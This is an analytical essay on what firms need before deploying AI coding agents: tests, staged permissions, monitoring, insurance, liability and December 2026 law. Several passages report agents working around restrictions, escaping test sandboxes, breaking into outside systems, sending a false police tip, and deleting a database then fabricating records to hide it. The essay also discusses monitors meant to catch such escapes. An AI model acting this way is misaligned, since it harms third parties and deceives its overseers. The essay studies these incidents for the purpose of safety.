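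The warnings result has two further weaknesses. Projects without files already had more warnings than expected before they adopted agents. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues included the repositories with earlier AI tools, the gap nearly vanished, with warnings rising 23% in projects without files and 20% in projects with them. The gap in complexity also shrank, but complexity still rose 54% without files and 36% with them.

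The projects with files were also larger and more popular. They had a median of 389 pull requests, compared with 87 in projects without files, and a median of 39 pull requests from agents, compared with 23. Agents may therefore have done about a tenth of the work in a typical project with files and about a quarter in one without. A smaller share of agent-written code could explain a smaller rise in complexity. But the amount of code added each month rose by more in the projects with files, which is hard to explain if agents did a smaller share of the work there.

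The two groups may also have used different agents. Agarwal and colleagues counted agents as a project's first AI tool only if they found no configuration files for GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf. The projects with files must therefore have written most of those files for other tools, such as Claude Code, or in a format that several tools share. The projects without files could have used any agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues could not observe which models the projects used, and they acknowledge that the projects with files may have used more capable ones.

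Only about seven of the 182 projects with files (3.8%) had one before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that some teams may have added files because quality was slipping, which would make the files look less useful than they are. Other teams may have added them because the agent was doing well and they wanted to use it more, which would have the opposite effect. Either way, the study can't show whether teams that prepare before adopting an agent do better.

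### Guidance, discipline or learning

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap, if it is real, and all three could apply at once. One is that the files may guide the agent directly. A rule that the agent must scan its code before finishing would almost automatically reduce warnings, though not necessarily accidents. Coding standards should also reduce duplication. Across all the repositories, the share of duplicated lines rose less in those with files (6% compared with 16%), but there was almost no difference where agents were the first AI tool.

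The files may instead be a sign of discipline. A team that writes down rules for its agent may also test more and review more strictly, and those habits, rather than the files, could be keeping its code simpler. If so, a careless team that copied the files would gain nothing.

Or the files may help a team learn, if people add a rule whenever the agent makes a mistake. But in a separate set of private repositories, from 27 companies, teams never revised 73.8% of the files after adding them, which makes this less likely. The records covered only about 14 months, so some files were too new to need revision, but most teams were evidently not using the files to record lessons. They may still have learned in ways the files don't show.

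An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could take a group of projects without instruction files and give standard ones to a random half. If complexity then rose less in that half, direct guidance would be at least part of the reason. If there was no difference, the discipline explanation would become more likely, although the result could also mean that standard files are less useful than ones a team writes for its own code.

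### Can a firm buy maturity, or prove that it has it?

A firm can move from level 1 to level 2 in minutes by copying another firm's instruction files. A placeholder file counts as much as a carefully maintained one, so the classification would stop being a useful signal if customers or insurers began to demand a particular level. It can also underrate firms, because a team that keeps its rules in an internal wiki counts as level 1 however good the rules are.

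Old instructions can also do harm. Amazon blamed one of its incidents on advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki, and an instruction file that nobody revises could mislead an agent in the same way. For example, a firm that moves its customer records to a new database has to update any file that directs the agent to the old one.

Formal assessments are harder to fake if outsiders check what people do as well as what the documents require. Outside teams assessed the firm in the severity study only about every two years for the first 12 years, and in the thirteenth year the firm dropped from level 3 to level 2. A certificate could therefore be out of date well before the next assessment, especially if an organization adopts an agent in the meantime, because older factories gave up some of their structured management practices after adopting AI. The Software Engineering Institute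 and several consultancies have recently published maturity models for AI, but according to Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, these rely on surveys of leaders and self-assessment, which are easier to get wrong.

Even an accurate maturity level does little to predict how many defects will escape from a particular project. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organizations, all at level 5. Their models' predictions were off by about 12% on average for effort and duration, but by about 49% for the number of defects customers found in the first three months. They conclude that a mature process makes results depend less on factors such as staff skills and schedule pressure. That may be right, but they did not compare these projects with any at lower levels, and a sample of 37 could easily miss real effects.

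Customers can't easily check a certificate against a firm's record, because mature firms may notice more problems and therefore report more failures and withdraw more agents. A better check would be to plant harmless faults in a test copy of the firm's software and count how many its process catches. A firm can buy the tools and training for such a process, but the result depends on whether its people use them.

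### When more process means more delay

In the studies from before AI agents, formal process seems to have saved time overall. Harter and colleagues found that higher maturity directly required more work, but the better quality saved even more because people had fewer defects to repair. Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, estimated from 161 projects that moving up one maturity level can reduce development effort by 4% to 11%.

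Agents could change this balance. Suppose a design review takes 2 hours and prevents an average of 4 hours of repairs, saving 2 hours overall. If an agent cuts the repair work to 1 hour but people still spend 2 hours on the review, the review takes an hour more than it saves. It would still keep just as many defects from reaching customers, but a firm that judged it only by its effect on productivity would drop it and become less safe.

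Some process steps add delay without adding safety. If a committee meets once a week to approve releases, a repair that is ready at a random moment waits three and a half days on average. If the repair closes a security flaw, customers stay exposed while it waits. The committee's review makes them safer only if it sometimes stops or changes a release, or if people prepare their work more carefully because they expect that it might.

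A firm can find the useless steps by recording how often each one leads someone to change or stop a release. But this method would undervalue protection against rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 would delete customer data, a firm making 2,000 changes a month would face such a change about every five months. An approval step for deletions could look useless for most of a year and still prevent more harm than all the firm's other checks.

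## Will better agents make these preconditions unnecessary?

Firms need tests, reviewers and careful working methods because agents make mistakes. An agent that made very few mistakes, or that wrote the tests, reviewed the code and repaired the failures itself, might make up for what a weak firm lacks. It would then substitute for the firm's own controls, so having either one would make the other less valuable. Weak firms would gain the most, and the difference between firms would shrink.

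### How reliable the agent would have to be

When the hypothetical firm doubled its output without adding reviewers or tests, escaped defects rose from 10 to 60 a month. With the same checks, the defect rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.83% to bring escaped defects back to 10. At that rate, a firm with the strong test pipeline would let fewer than one defect a month escape. The weaker firm would still have 12 times as many, but the gap would shrink from 55 defects a month to about 9.

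When the defect rate is below 0.83%, the pipeline is no longer a precondition, because the agent makes even the firm without the pipeline safer. The agent and the pipeline remain complements until the defect rate falls below about 0.18%. At 0.1%, for example, the agent cuts escaped defects from 10 to 1.2 without the pipeline and from 8 to 0.1 with it, so it prevents more defects at the firm without the pipeline.

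Output may more than double, though. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). Agents opened over 40% of the site's pull requests that month, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). New users and projects probably account for some of this growth. But if the hypothetical firm's changes grew fivefold, its reviewers could read only a fifth of them and would catch 16% of the defects. The defect rate would then have to fall to 0.24%, about a twenty-first of its old level, because the extra changes would bring more defects and reviewers would read a smaller share of the changes.

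A firm can combine several smaller improvements. Fivefold growth in output would not increase total harm if the share of changes that are defective, the share of defects that escape and the harm per escaped defect each fell by about 42%. If output only doubled and the agent made half as many mistakes per change, it would introduce 50 defects a month. If an AI reviewer caught 72% of those, and people read half the changes and caught 80% of the remaining defects in them, about 8 would escape, slightly fewer than the original 10.

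Agents may also help with repairs, which would reduce the harm per escaped defect. *Benchmarking AI models across CI/CD stages* (Dias, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,800 diagnoses of problems from real test and release pipelines. Seven models tied for first, and the most expensive cost 48 times as much as the cheapest. If cheap models can do this work well, firms with few experts can afford the help. However, the models may have tied because the tasks were too easy to tell them apart, and finding the cause of a failure is only part of repairing it.

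Some evidence suggests that newer models also do less damage. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, that model took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of cases in one coding test, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. The testers had supplied the beginning of the model's response, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Even if the rate halved, twice as many tasks would lead to the same number of destructive actions.

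### Fewer failed builds, more unfinished work

CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests software, so it has records of how often builds and tests fail. It calls each automated series of steps a workflow. Some workflows run on a project's main branch, the shared version of the code that a firm usually releases from, and others run on feature branches, which are separate copies for unfinished work.

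The success rate for workflows on main branches was about 85% in 2023 and 2024. By early 2026 it had dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years, according to CircleCI's February 2026 summary. In the same summary, a typical team took 72 minutes to repair a broken main branch, 13% longer than a year before. The success rate was 76.7% in CircleCI's July 2026 update, still well below the 90% the company recommends.

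The recovery continued in the third quarter. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes CircleCI's data on more than 22 million workflows from August. Success rates on main branches had recovered from the five-year low, and developers were fixing broken main branches sooner. Main-branch activity had grown by 17% since the first quarter. If the failure rate in August was no higher than in the second quarter, there would have been about 7% fewer failures than early in the year, despite the extra activity.

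These are failed checks, not incidents. A failed test on the main branch may stop a defect from reaching customers, so a firm could raise its success rate by deleting useful tests. CircleCI's customers don't seem to have done this, since they ran more validation per workflow while their success rates rose. That makes it more likely that their code improved, but it doesn't show that fewer defects reached customers.

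Better agents could have caused the improvement by making fewer mistakes or running the tests before submitting their work. Organizations could also have caused it by limiting the size of changes or checking them earlier. CircleCI's *2026 q2 state of software delivery report* (2026) attributes review backlogs and complicated failures to large, untrusted changes, so smaller changes alone might have helped. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare teams that upgraded their agent but kept the same checks with teams that kept the same agent but improved their checks. Both causes probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much.

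Teams grew further apart in speed, whereas one would expect them to become more alike if agents were replacing what weaker teams lacked. The busiest 5% of main-branch workflows ran 10.4 times as often as the median one, up from 9.1 times in the previous quarter. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that the average pipeline in the top 5% in CircleCI's earlier report took only six seconds, which is hardly long enough to build and test a serious change. A team that runs its pipeline more often also isn't necessarily safer.

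Unfinished work also grew. Since the first quarter, activity on feature branches had risen by 40%, more than twice the increase on main branches. Confident Commit explains the likely effect with Little's law, a formula from 1961:

average time to finish a change = average number of unfinished changes ÷ number finished per week

A team with 20 unfinished changes that finishes 10 a week takes two weeks to finish each one. If agents let it work on 40 at once but it still finishes 10 a week, each takes four weeks. If unfinished work grew by 40% and the number of changes finished each week by 17%, each change would take about 20% longer. The delay matters for safety if the change is a security fix. An old change is also riskier to merge, because other people have altered the surrounding code.

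CircleCI has a commercial reason to present testing as the main obstacle to getting value from AI. But its data give the optimistic case some support, because failures became less common while activity grew.

### Better agents get more access

An organization can lose the benefit of a more reliable agent by giving it more access. Suppose an agent that can only propose changes makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, and each mistake costs $500. Its successor makes one in 10,000 tasks, so the organization gives it access to live systems, where a serious mistake costs $50,000. The expected cost per task rises from $0.50 to $5.

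Agents with more access also have more ways around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how its Claude models, working on real websites, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own page-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The same habit helps an agent recover when a command fails for a trivial reason, but it causes trouble when somebody put the obstacle there on purpose.

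Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore can't tell from these cases whether such behavior is becoming more or less common as models improve.

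### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One Philadelphia police page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

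The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the process responsible and added a validation step for future tests.

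Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so this case is poor evidence that more capable agents are more dangerous. A better model might have inferred that nobody wanted it to invent evidence in a murder case. Clearer instructions might also have helped. According to a Korean-language summary by the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits, but expects vague tasks to remain common in real use.

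However, more capable models have still taken actions they shouldn't have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary firm should expect a much lower rate.

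Anthropic lacked timely detection in the Philadelphia case. It took more than two months to find the tip, even though it had developed the model, employs many specialists in its behavior and had records of what the model did. If the process had sent one false tip a week, about ten would have gone out before anyone noticed. A model half as likely to misbehave would have sent about five. Monitoring that raised an alarm within a week would have limited the damage to one or two tips, even with the same model.

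There have been other delays. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Outside testers from METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October.

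Anthropic responded to its security incidents by reassigning staff as well as improving its software. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Economists would call this a complementary investment, and a company with some of the world's most capable agents evidently still needed it.

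### Why an agent can't vouch for its own permissions

An agent can replace some of a firm's controls against ordinary defects because people can check its work against an independent standard. At the online shop, a separate agent can check whether the discounted price matches the original request, and the firm can plant faults to measure how reliable those checks are. If the agent catches as many of the important kinds of fault as the human reviewers did, the firm loses little by relying on it.

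The deployer decides what an agent is allowed to do, and the agent may be wrong about what that is. SecurityWeek reports that in the January case, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorized exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic asked afterwards, the model consistently said it had believed its actions were sanctioned. The testing setup had mistakenly connected it to the open internet, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

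Asking such an agent to confirm that it has permission would achieve little. If it takes 100 unauthorized actions and wrongly believes that 90 of them are permitted, honest answers can expose at most 10. Blocking it from sending anything to websites outside an approved list would work whatever it believed, as long as it could not change the list or get around the block.

The independent check can itself use AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result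 doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the tools would miss.

As agents improve, their remaining failures also become harder to find by reading a sample of their work. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year and staff read the records of 1,000, chosen at random. If one task in 10,000 involves an unauthorized action, there will be about 100 such actions, and staff will have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. If a new version cuts the rate to one in 100,000, there will still be about 10, but the chance of seeing one falls to about 1%. The firm would need to scan every record automatically, as Anthropic did when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged.

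## What should decide who may deploy agents, and how freely?

The organization that deploys an agent decides what the agent may do. It knows its own code, staff and customers better than any regulator or developer, and it can withdraw a permission within minutes. But it profits from the agent's work and may not pay for all the damage the agent causes, so a decision that makes sense for the organization can be bad for everyone else.

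### Rolling an agent out in stages

A firm can introduce an agent in stages, much as it would release a risky new version of its software. It first measures its incidents and its catch rate without the agent. Incidents take months to accumulate, but the firm can measure its catch rate within days by planting harmless faults in a test copy of the software. If it plants 200 faults and catches 160, its catch rate is 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. With only 50 faults, the margin would be 11 points, too wide to rule out the 90% the firm would need to keep missed faults from increasing if the agent doubled the firm's output.

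Next, the firm builds up its scarcest control. To find it, engineers can take the last 20 or 30 incidents and work out which check could have stopped or shortened each one. Seattle's children's hospital studied Pittsburgh's problems in a similar way before it installed its ordering software. Past incidents can mislead, though, because an agent changes which controls are scarce. Reviewers with time to spare today may not keep up if the number of changes doubles, so the firm has to judge each control against the volume of changes it expects.

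The firm then widens the agent's permissions one class of action at a time. If it gave the agent permission to merge changes and to alter live settings in the same week, and incidents then rose, the firm would not know which permission to withdraw.

| What the agent may do | How the firm undoes a mistake | What the firm needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Propose changes | Rejects them | Tests, and reviewers with time to spare |
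| Merge changes that pass every test | Reverses the merge | A catch rate above the break-even level |
| Release to 1% of customers | Restores the old version | Separate monitoring of those customers and a rehearsed rollback |
| Change live settings | Restores the saved settings | Automatic alarms and a saved copy of every setting |
| Delete data, pay money or send messages | Often can't | A delay or a person's approval for each action |

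Reading files needs its own row, even though it looks harmless. An agent that can read customer records and reach the internet can leak them, and nobody can undo a leak.

Before giving an agent a new permission, the firm should decide how many incidents in a month would make it withdraw that permission. Suppose it averages 10 incidents a month and sets the limit at 16. If nothing has changed, chance alone will push it over the limit about once every three years. If the average has doubled, it will exceed the limit in about 78% of months. The firm should choose the number in advance because, after a bad month, people who like the agent will have reasons to call it a fluke. For irreversible actions, one unauthorized action should be enough for the firm to withdraw the permission.

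A firm also needs to repeat the planted-fault test after each step, because older factories lost some of their good management practices after adopting AI. It has reason to repeat the test for a new version of the agent too.

### One decision, with numbers

Suppose an online shop's agent proposes 1,000 live actions a month, of which 950 are changes to settings and 50 are deletions of old records. An engineer could approve each one, which would cost $10 in time per action and catch 80% of the mistakes.

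One settings change in 100 is wrong, and each mistake costs $500 because an alarm restores the old settings within minutes. One deletion in 1,000 destroys records that the shop still needs, and each of those mistakes costs $2 million. For $1,000 a month in storage, the shop could also keep deleted records recoverable for 30 days, which would cut the cost of a wrong deletion to $5,000.

| Average monthly cost | Settings changes | Deletions |
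|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | $4,750 | $100,000 |
| An engineer approves each action | $10,450 | $20,500 |
| The agent acts alone, but records stay recoverable | Not applicable | $1,250 |

The shop should let the agent change settings freely, even though it makes far more mistakes with settings than with deletions. It should not let the agent permanently delete records, even with approval, because the shop can easily make deletions reversible. Reversible deletion protects the records only if the agent cannot empty the recovery store and somebody notices a wrong deletion within 30 days.

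Agents have made irreversible mistakes of this kind. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the email inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss.

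An agent's record can justify giving it more freedom where mistakes are common and cheap, but not where they are rare and expensive. In six months the shop would see about 57 wrong settings changes, enough to estimate the error rate fairly well. It would also see 300 deletions, probably all correct. But 300 correct deletions are consistent with an error rate as high as 1%, ten times the rate in the example, and at that rate unapproved deletions would cost an average of $1 million a month. Since the shop can't wait for proof that the agent makes no wrong deletions, it has to limit what one can cost.

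### When other people bear the loss

Suppose a control costs $100,000 a year and prevents $300,000 of expected harm. It is worth having, but if the firm bears only 20% of the harm, the control saves it $60,000, so the firm would lose $40,000 by buying it. The other $240,000 of harm falls on customers whose data leaks, businesses that rely on the service, or strangers whose computers the agent attacks. The firm would buy the control only if it bore at least a third of the harm.

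Nobody in this example is careless, and the firm already has the numbers right, so better training or a better risk assessment would not change its decision.

The gap is wider for harm that many deployers cause together. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one model could therefore cause failures at thousands of firms in the same week, when repair specialists and backup suppliers are already busy. Each firm's share of that congestion is too small to affect its own decision.

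### Four ways to close the gap

If people who suffer harm can make the firm pay for it, the firm has a reason to prevent it. Even imperfect liability could be enough: in the example, the firm's own stake would match the $100,000 price of the control if the victims recovered just a sixth of their $240,000.

However, they would have to show who was at fault. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* explains that a business may blame the agent's developer, who may reply that the business set it up wrongly. The Casualty Actuarial Society points out that in the OpenClaw case, it was hard even to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Liability also deters a firm less when the damage could exceed what the firm owns. A firm worth $5 million with a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 million of damage causes $500,000 of expected harm a year, but its own expected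 loss is at most $50,000.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that there is money to pay for harm, but it can also destroy the incentive that liability creates. If the firm were liable for all $300,000 of harm but bought full cover at a flat price, the control would save it nothing. Economists call this moral hazard. To avoid it, the insurer has to charge firms with the control at least $100,000 less than firms without it, so it needs to know that the control exists and works.

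Insurers have struggled with this before. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers could price risk but had no good way to make customers safer by verifying their controls.

Insurance for agents is at an earlier stage. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from "silent coverage", meaning older policies that cover the risk without mentioning or charging for it. Under such a policy, a careless deployer pays the same as a careful one. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, the body that drafts standard US policies introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability insurance in January 2026. An exclusion restores a deployer's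 reason to be careful but makes victims less likely to get paid.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to test each customer's agent and base premiums on the results and the safeguards in place, because agents change too fast for past losses to be a good guide. Trout works for a company that sells such insurance and could profit from the proposal. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests higher premiums for agents with more autonomy, unless the deployer adds safety mechanisms. Detailed records of agents' actions could help insurers and deployers decide where to put those mechanisms. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu (2026) analyzed 1,000 records of coding tasks and found that controls adjusted to each record cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The study didn't test insured firms, so the reduction in practice could be much smaller.

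Insurers like to cite electrical safety as a precedent. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark of approval became a condition of insurance and later part of the law. A similar mark for agents would leave out much of the risk, because a certified agent can still double the incidents at a firm with no tests. The insurer would have to inspect the firm as well as the agent.

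The amount of cover matters too. For the most advanced AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for a "narrow, deep and restrictive" insurance requirement over a "broad, shallow and permissive" one. A firm with $1 million of cover for every imaginable mishap still could not pay for a $50 million disaster.

Audits could give insurers and courts the verification they lack, if the auditors are competent and independent. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom offer to assess AI systems, though few if any hold national accreditation. The deployer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. An auditor who plants faults and measures how long a rollback takes will learn more than one who reads the firm's policies, and will find it harder to hide leniency.

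A legal duty works even if no victim sues, so it is useful for harm that is spread over many people or that nobody can trace to an agent. But lawmakers revise rules slowly, and a rule requiring a person to read every change might become wasteful within a year. Duties to keep records, to be able to stop the agent and to restrict irreversible actions should stay useful for longer, because they make sense for almost any agent.

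These remedies depend on one another. Liability gives the firm a reason to act, insurance makes sure it can pay, and an audit lets the insurer reward controls the firm actually has. For irreversible harm to strangers, a direct duty to prevent it is probably still necessary, since compensation can't make leaked medical records private again.

### What developers can do

An agent's developer chooses its default permissions, and many customers will never change them. A safe default would let the agent propose changes but not delete live data. Requiring approval for every action protects less well, because many developers often approve some kinds of action without looking closely, as Wu and colleagues found. It is probably better to block a few irreversible actions outright and let routine ones through, so that the remaining requests are rare enough for people to read.

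A developer could also make an agent's permissions depend on the customer's controls. The agent might be allowed to merge its own changes only if the project requires passing tests, and to reach live systems only if the customer has rehearsed a rollback in the last 90 days. Software can check both conditions. Trout and colleagues similarly propose that insurers work with developers to monitor policyholders' controls. Customers would have to let the developer see more of their operations, which some would refuse for good reasons. A developer that imposed such conditions alone might also lose customers to a less demanding rival, so insurers or regulators may have to set the same conditions for everyone.

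Developers could also evaluate an agent in several simulated firms, some with good software tests and some with few, and report the defects each firm fails to catch. Most evaluations use a fixed set of tasks and produce one score, which can't show how the agent will do at a firm with poor tests or an outdated wiki.

Suppose agent A lets 2 defects escape per 100 tasks at the firm with good tests and 12 at the firm with poor ones, while agent B lets 3 escape at the first firm and 6 at the second. If the developers tested equally often in both settings, agent B would have the better average. A firm with good tests that relied on that average would buy agent B, even though agent A would let fewer defects escape there.

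### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that imposes duties on deployers, but most of those duties cover only high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure. An agent that edits a shop's discount code would not normally count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. The duty to suspend works like the preset limit in a staged rollout, though the firm still has to decide what counts as a warning.

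The duty to follow instructions gives developers legal influence over how deployers use high-risk agents. If a developer's instructions forbade such an agent to delete records without approval, a deployer who let it do so would break the law as well as the contract.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, which might not be long enough. Anthropic didn't discover a January 2026 break-in by one of its models until August. By then, a firm that kept records for only six months would have erased the evidence.

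None of these duties applies yet. The European Union had planned to apply them from August 2026 but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change so often that they may not keep this exemption for long. Under a separate duty, deployers of every kind of AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but the amended law does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

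The three US state laws on advanced AI apply to developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

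| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

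New York's version also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Ordinary deployers have no duties under these laws. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York's act does not regulate deployers as a class, and Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* makes the same point about Illinois. Shumaker, a law firm, still expects the Illinois act to change what customers ask for in contracts, because they will be able to read developers' disclosures and audit summaries. But the audits concern catastrophic risk, so a shop can't use them to judge whether its own tests are good enough for the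 agent it is about to buy.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

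California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint also addresses the incentive gap, arguing that other people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

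OpenAI disputes the state's case. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

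The state is suing under laws against unfair or deceptive business practices and against public nuisances, which are interference with rights that a community shares. It is asking for court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Either way, orders to change how OpenAI tests its agents would probably affect safety more than the penalties would.

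The question for deployers is whether a company is responsible when its agents do damage that nobody asked for but that its weak safeguards made likely. OpenAI both built and ran the agents. A ruling against OpenAI might worry any firm that gives an agent more access than it can monitor.

The ruling might not apply that broadly, though. OpenAI had removed protections that its public models have, and the complaint relies partly on its public promises about safety, which an ordinary deployer may never have made. The parties could also settle before any court decides. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT raises broader legal theories. Its ten counts include negligence, which depends on a lack of reasonable care, and strict liability, which does not (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). But that case concerns a chatbot's effects on the public,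 not an agent with access to live systems.

### Objections to readiness rules

Some people would go further and require deployers to show that they are ready before giving an agent much freedom. Such a rule could favour large firms, because a $50,000 audit costs $5,000 per engineer at a firm with 10 engineers and $10 per engineer at a firm with 5,000. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as the US state laws do for small developers, but a small firm may hold a million customers' records. Basing the requirement on what the agent is allowed to do makes more sense. A small firm whose agent only proposes changes would then need no audit, and one whose agent can delete customer data would need the same safeguards as a large firm.

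Firms could also respond with documents instead of controls. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that real evidence would name the reviewer, list the events that trigger intervention and record what happened when the system misbehaved. Some proposed laws would make the problem worse. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publishing condition without preventing any incidents.

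Regulators can reduce this problem by testing how well firms perform, for instance with planted faults and surprise rollback drills. Firms will prepare for those tests too, but if the planted faults keep changing, a firm that gets better at finding them will probably get better at finding real ones.

A harder objection is that most of the evidence for these preconditions is correlational. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that cyber insurers still struggle to work out which security controls reduce risk most, despite increasingly detailed questionnaires. A rule based on weak evidence could force thousands of firms to buy something that doesn't make them safer.

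The objection applies to some controls much more than others. An agent is less likely to destroy a database if it has no permission to delete it, and a tested backup reduces the loss. Neither claim depends on a correlation. The case for instruction files or a particular maturity level is far weaker, and no law should require them on present evidence. The case for review and testing falls in between, so a regulator could require firms to measure the share of errors that review and testing catch without prescribing how to raise it.

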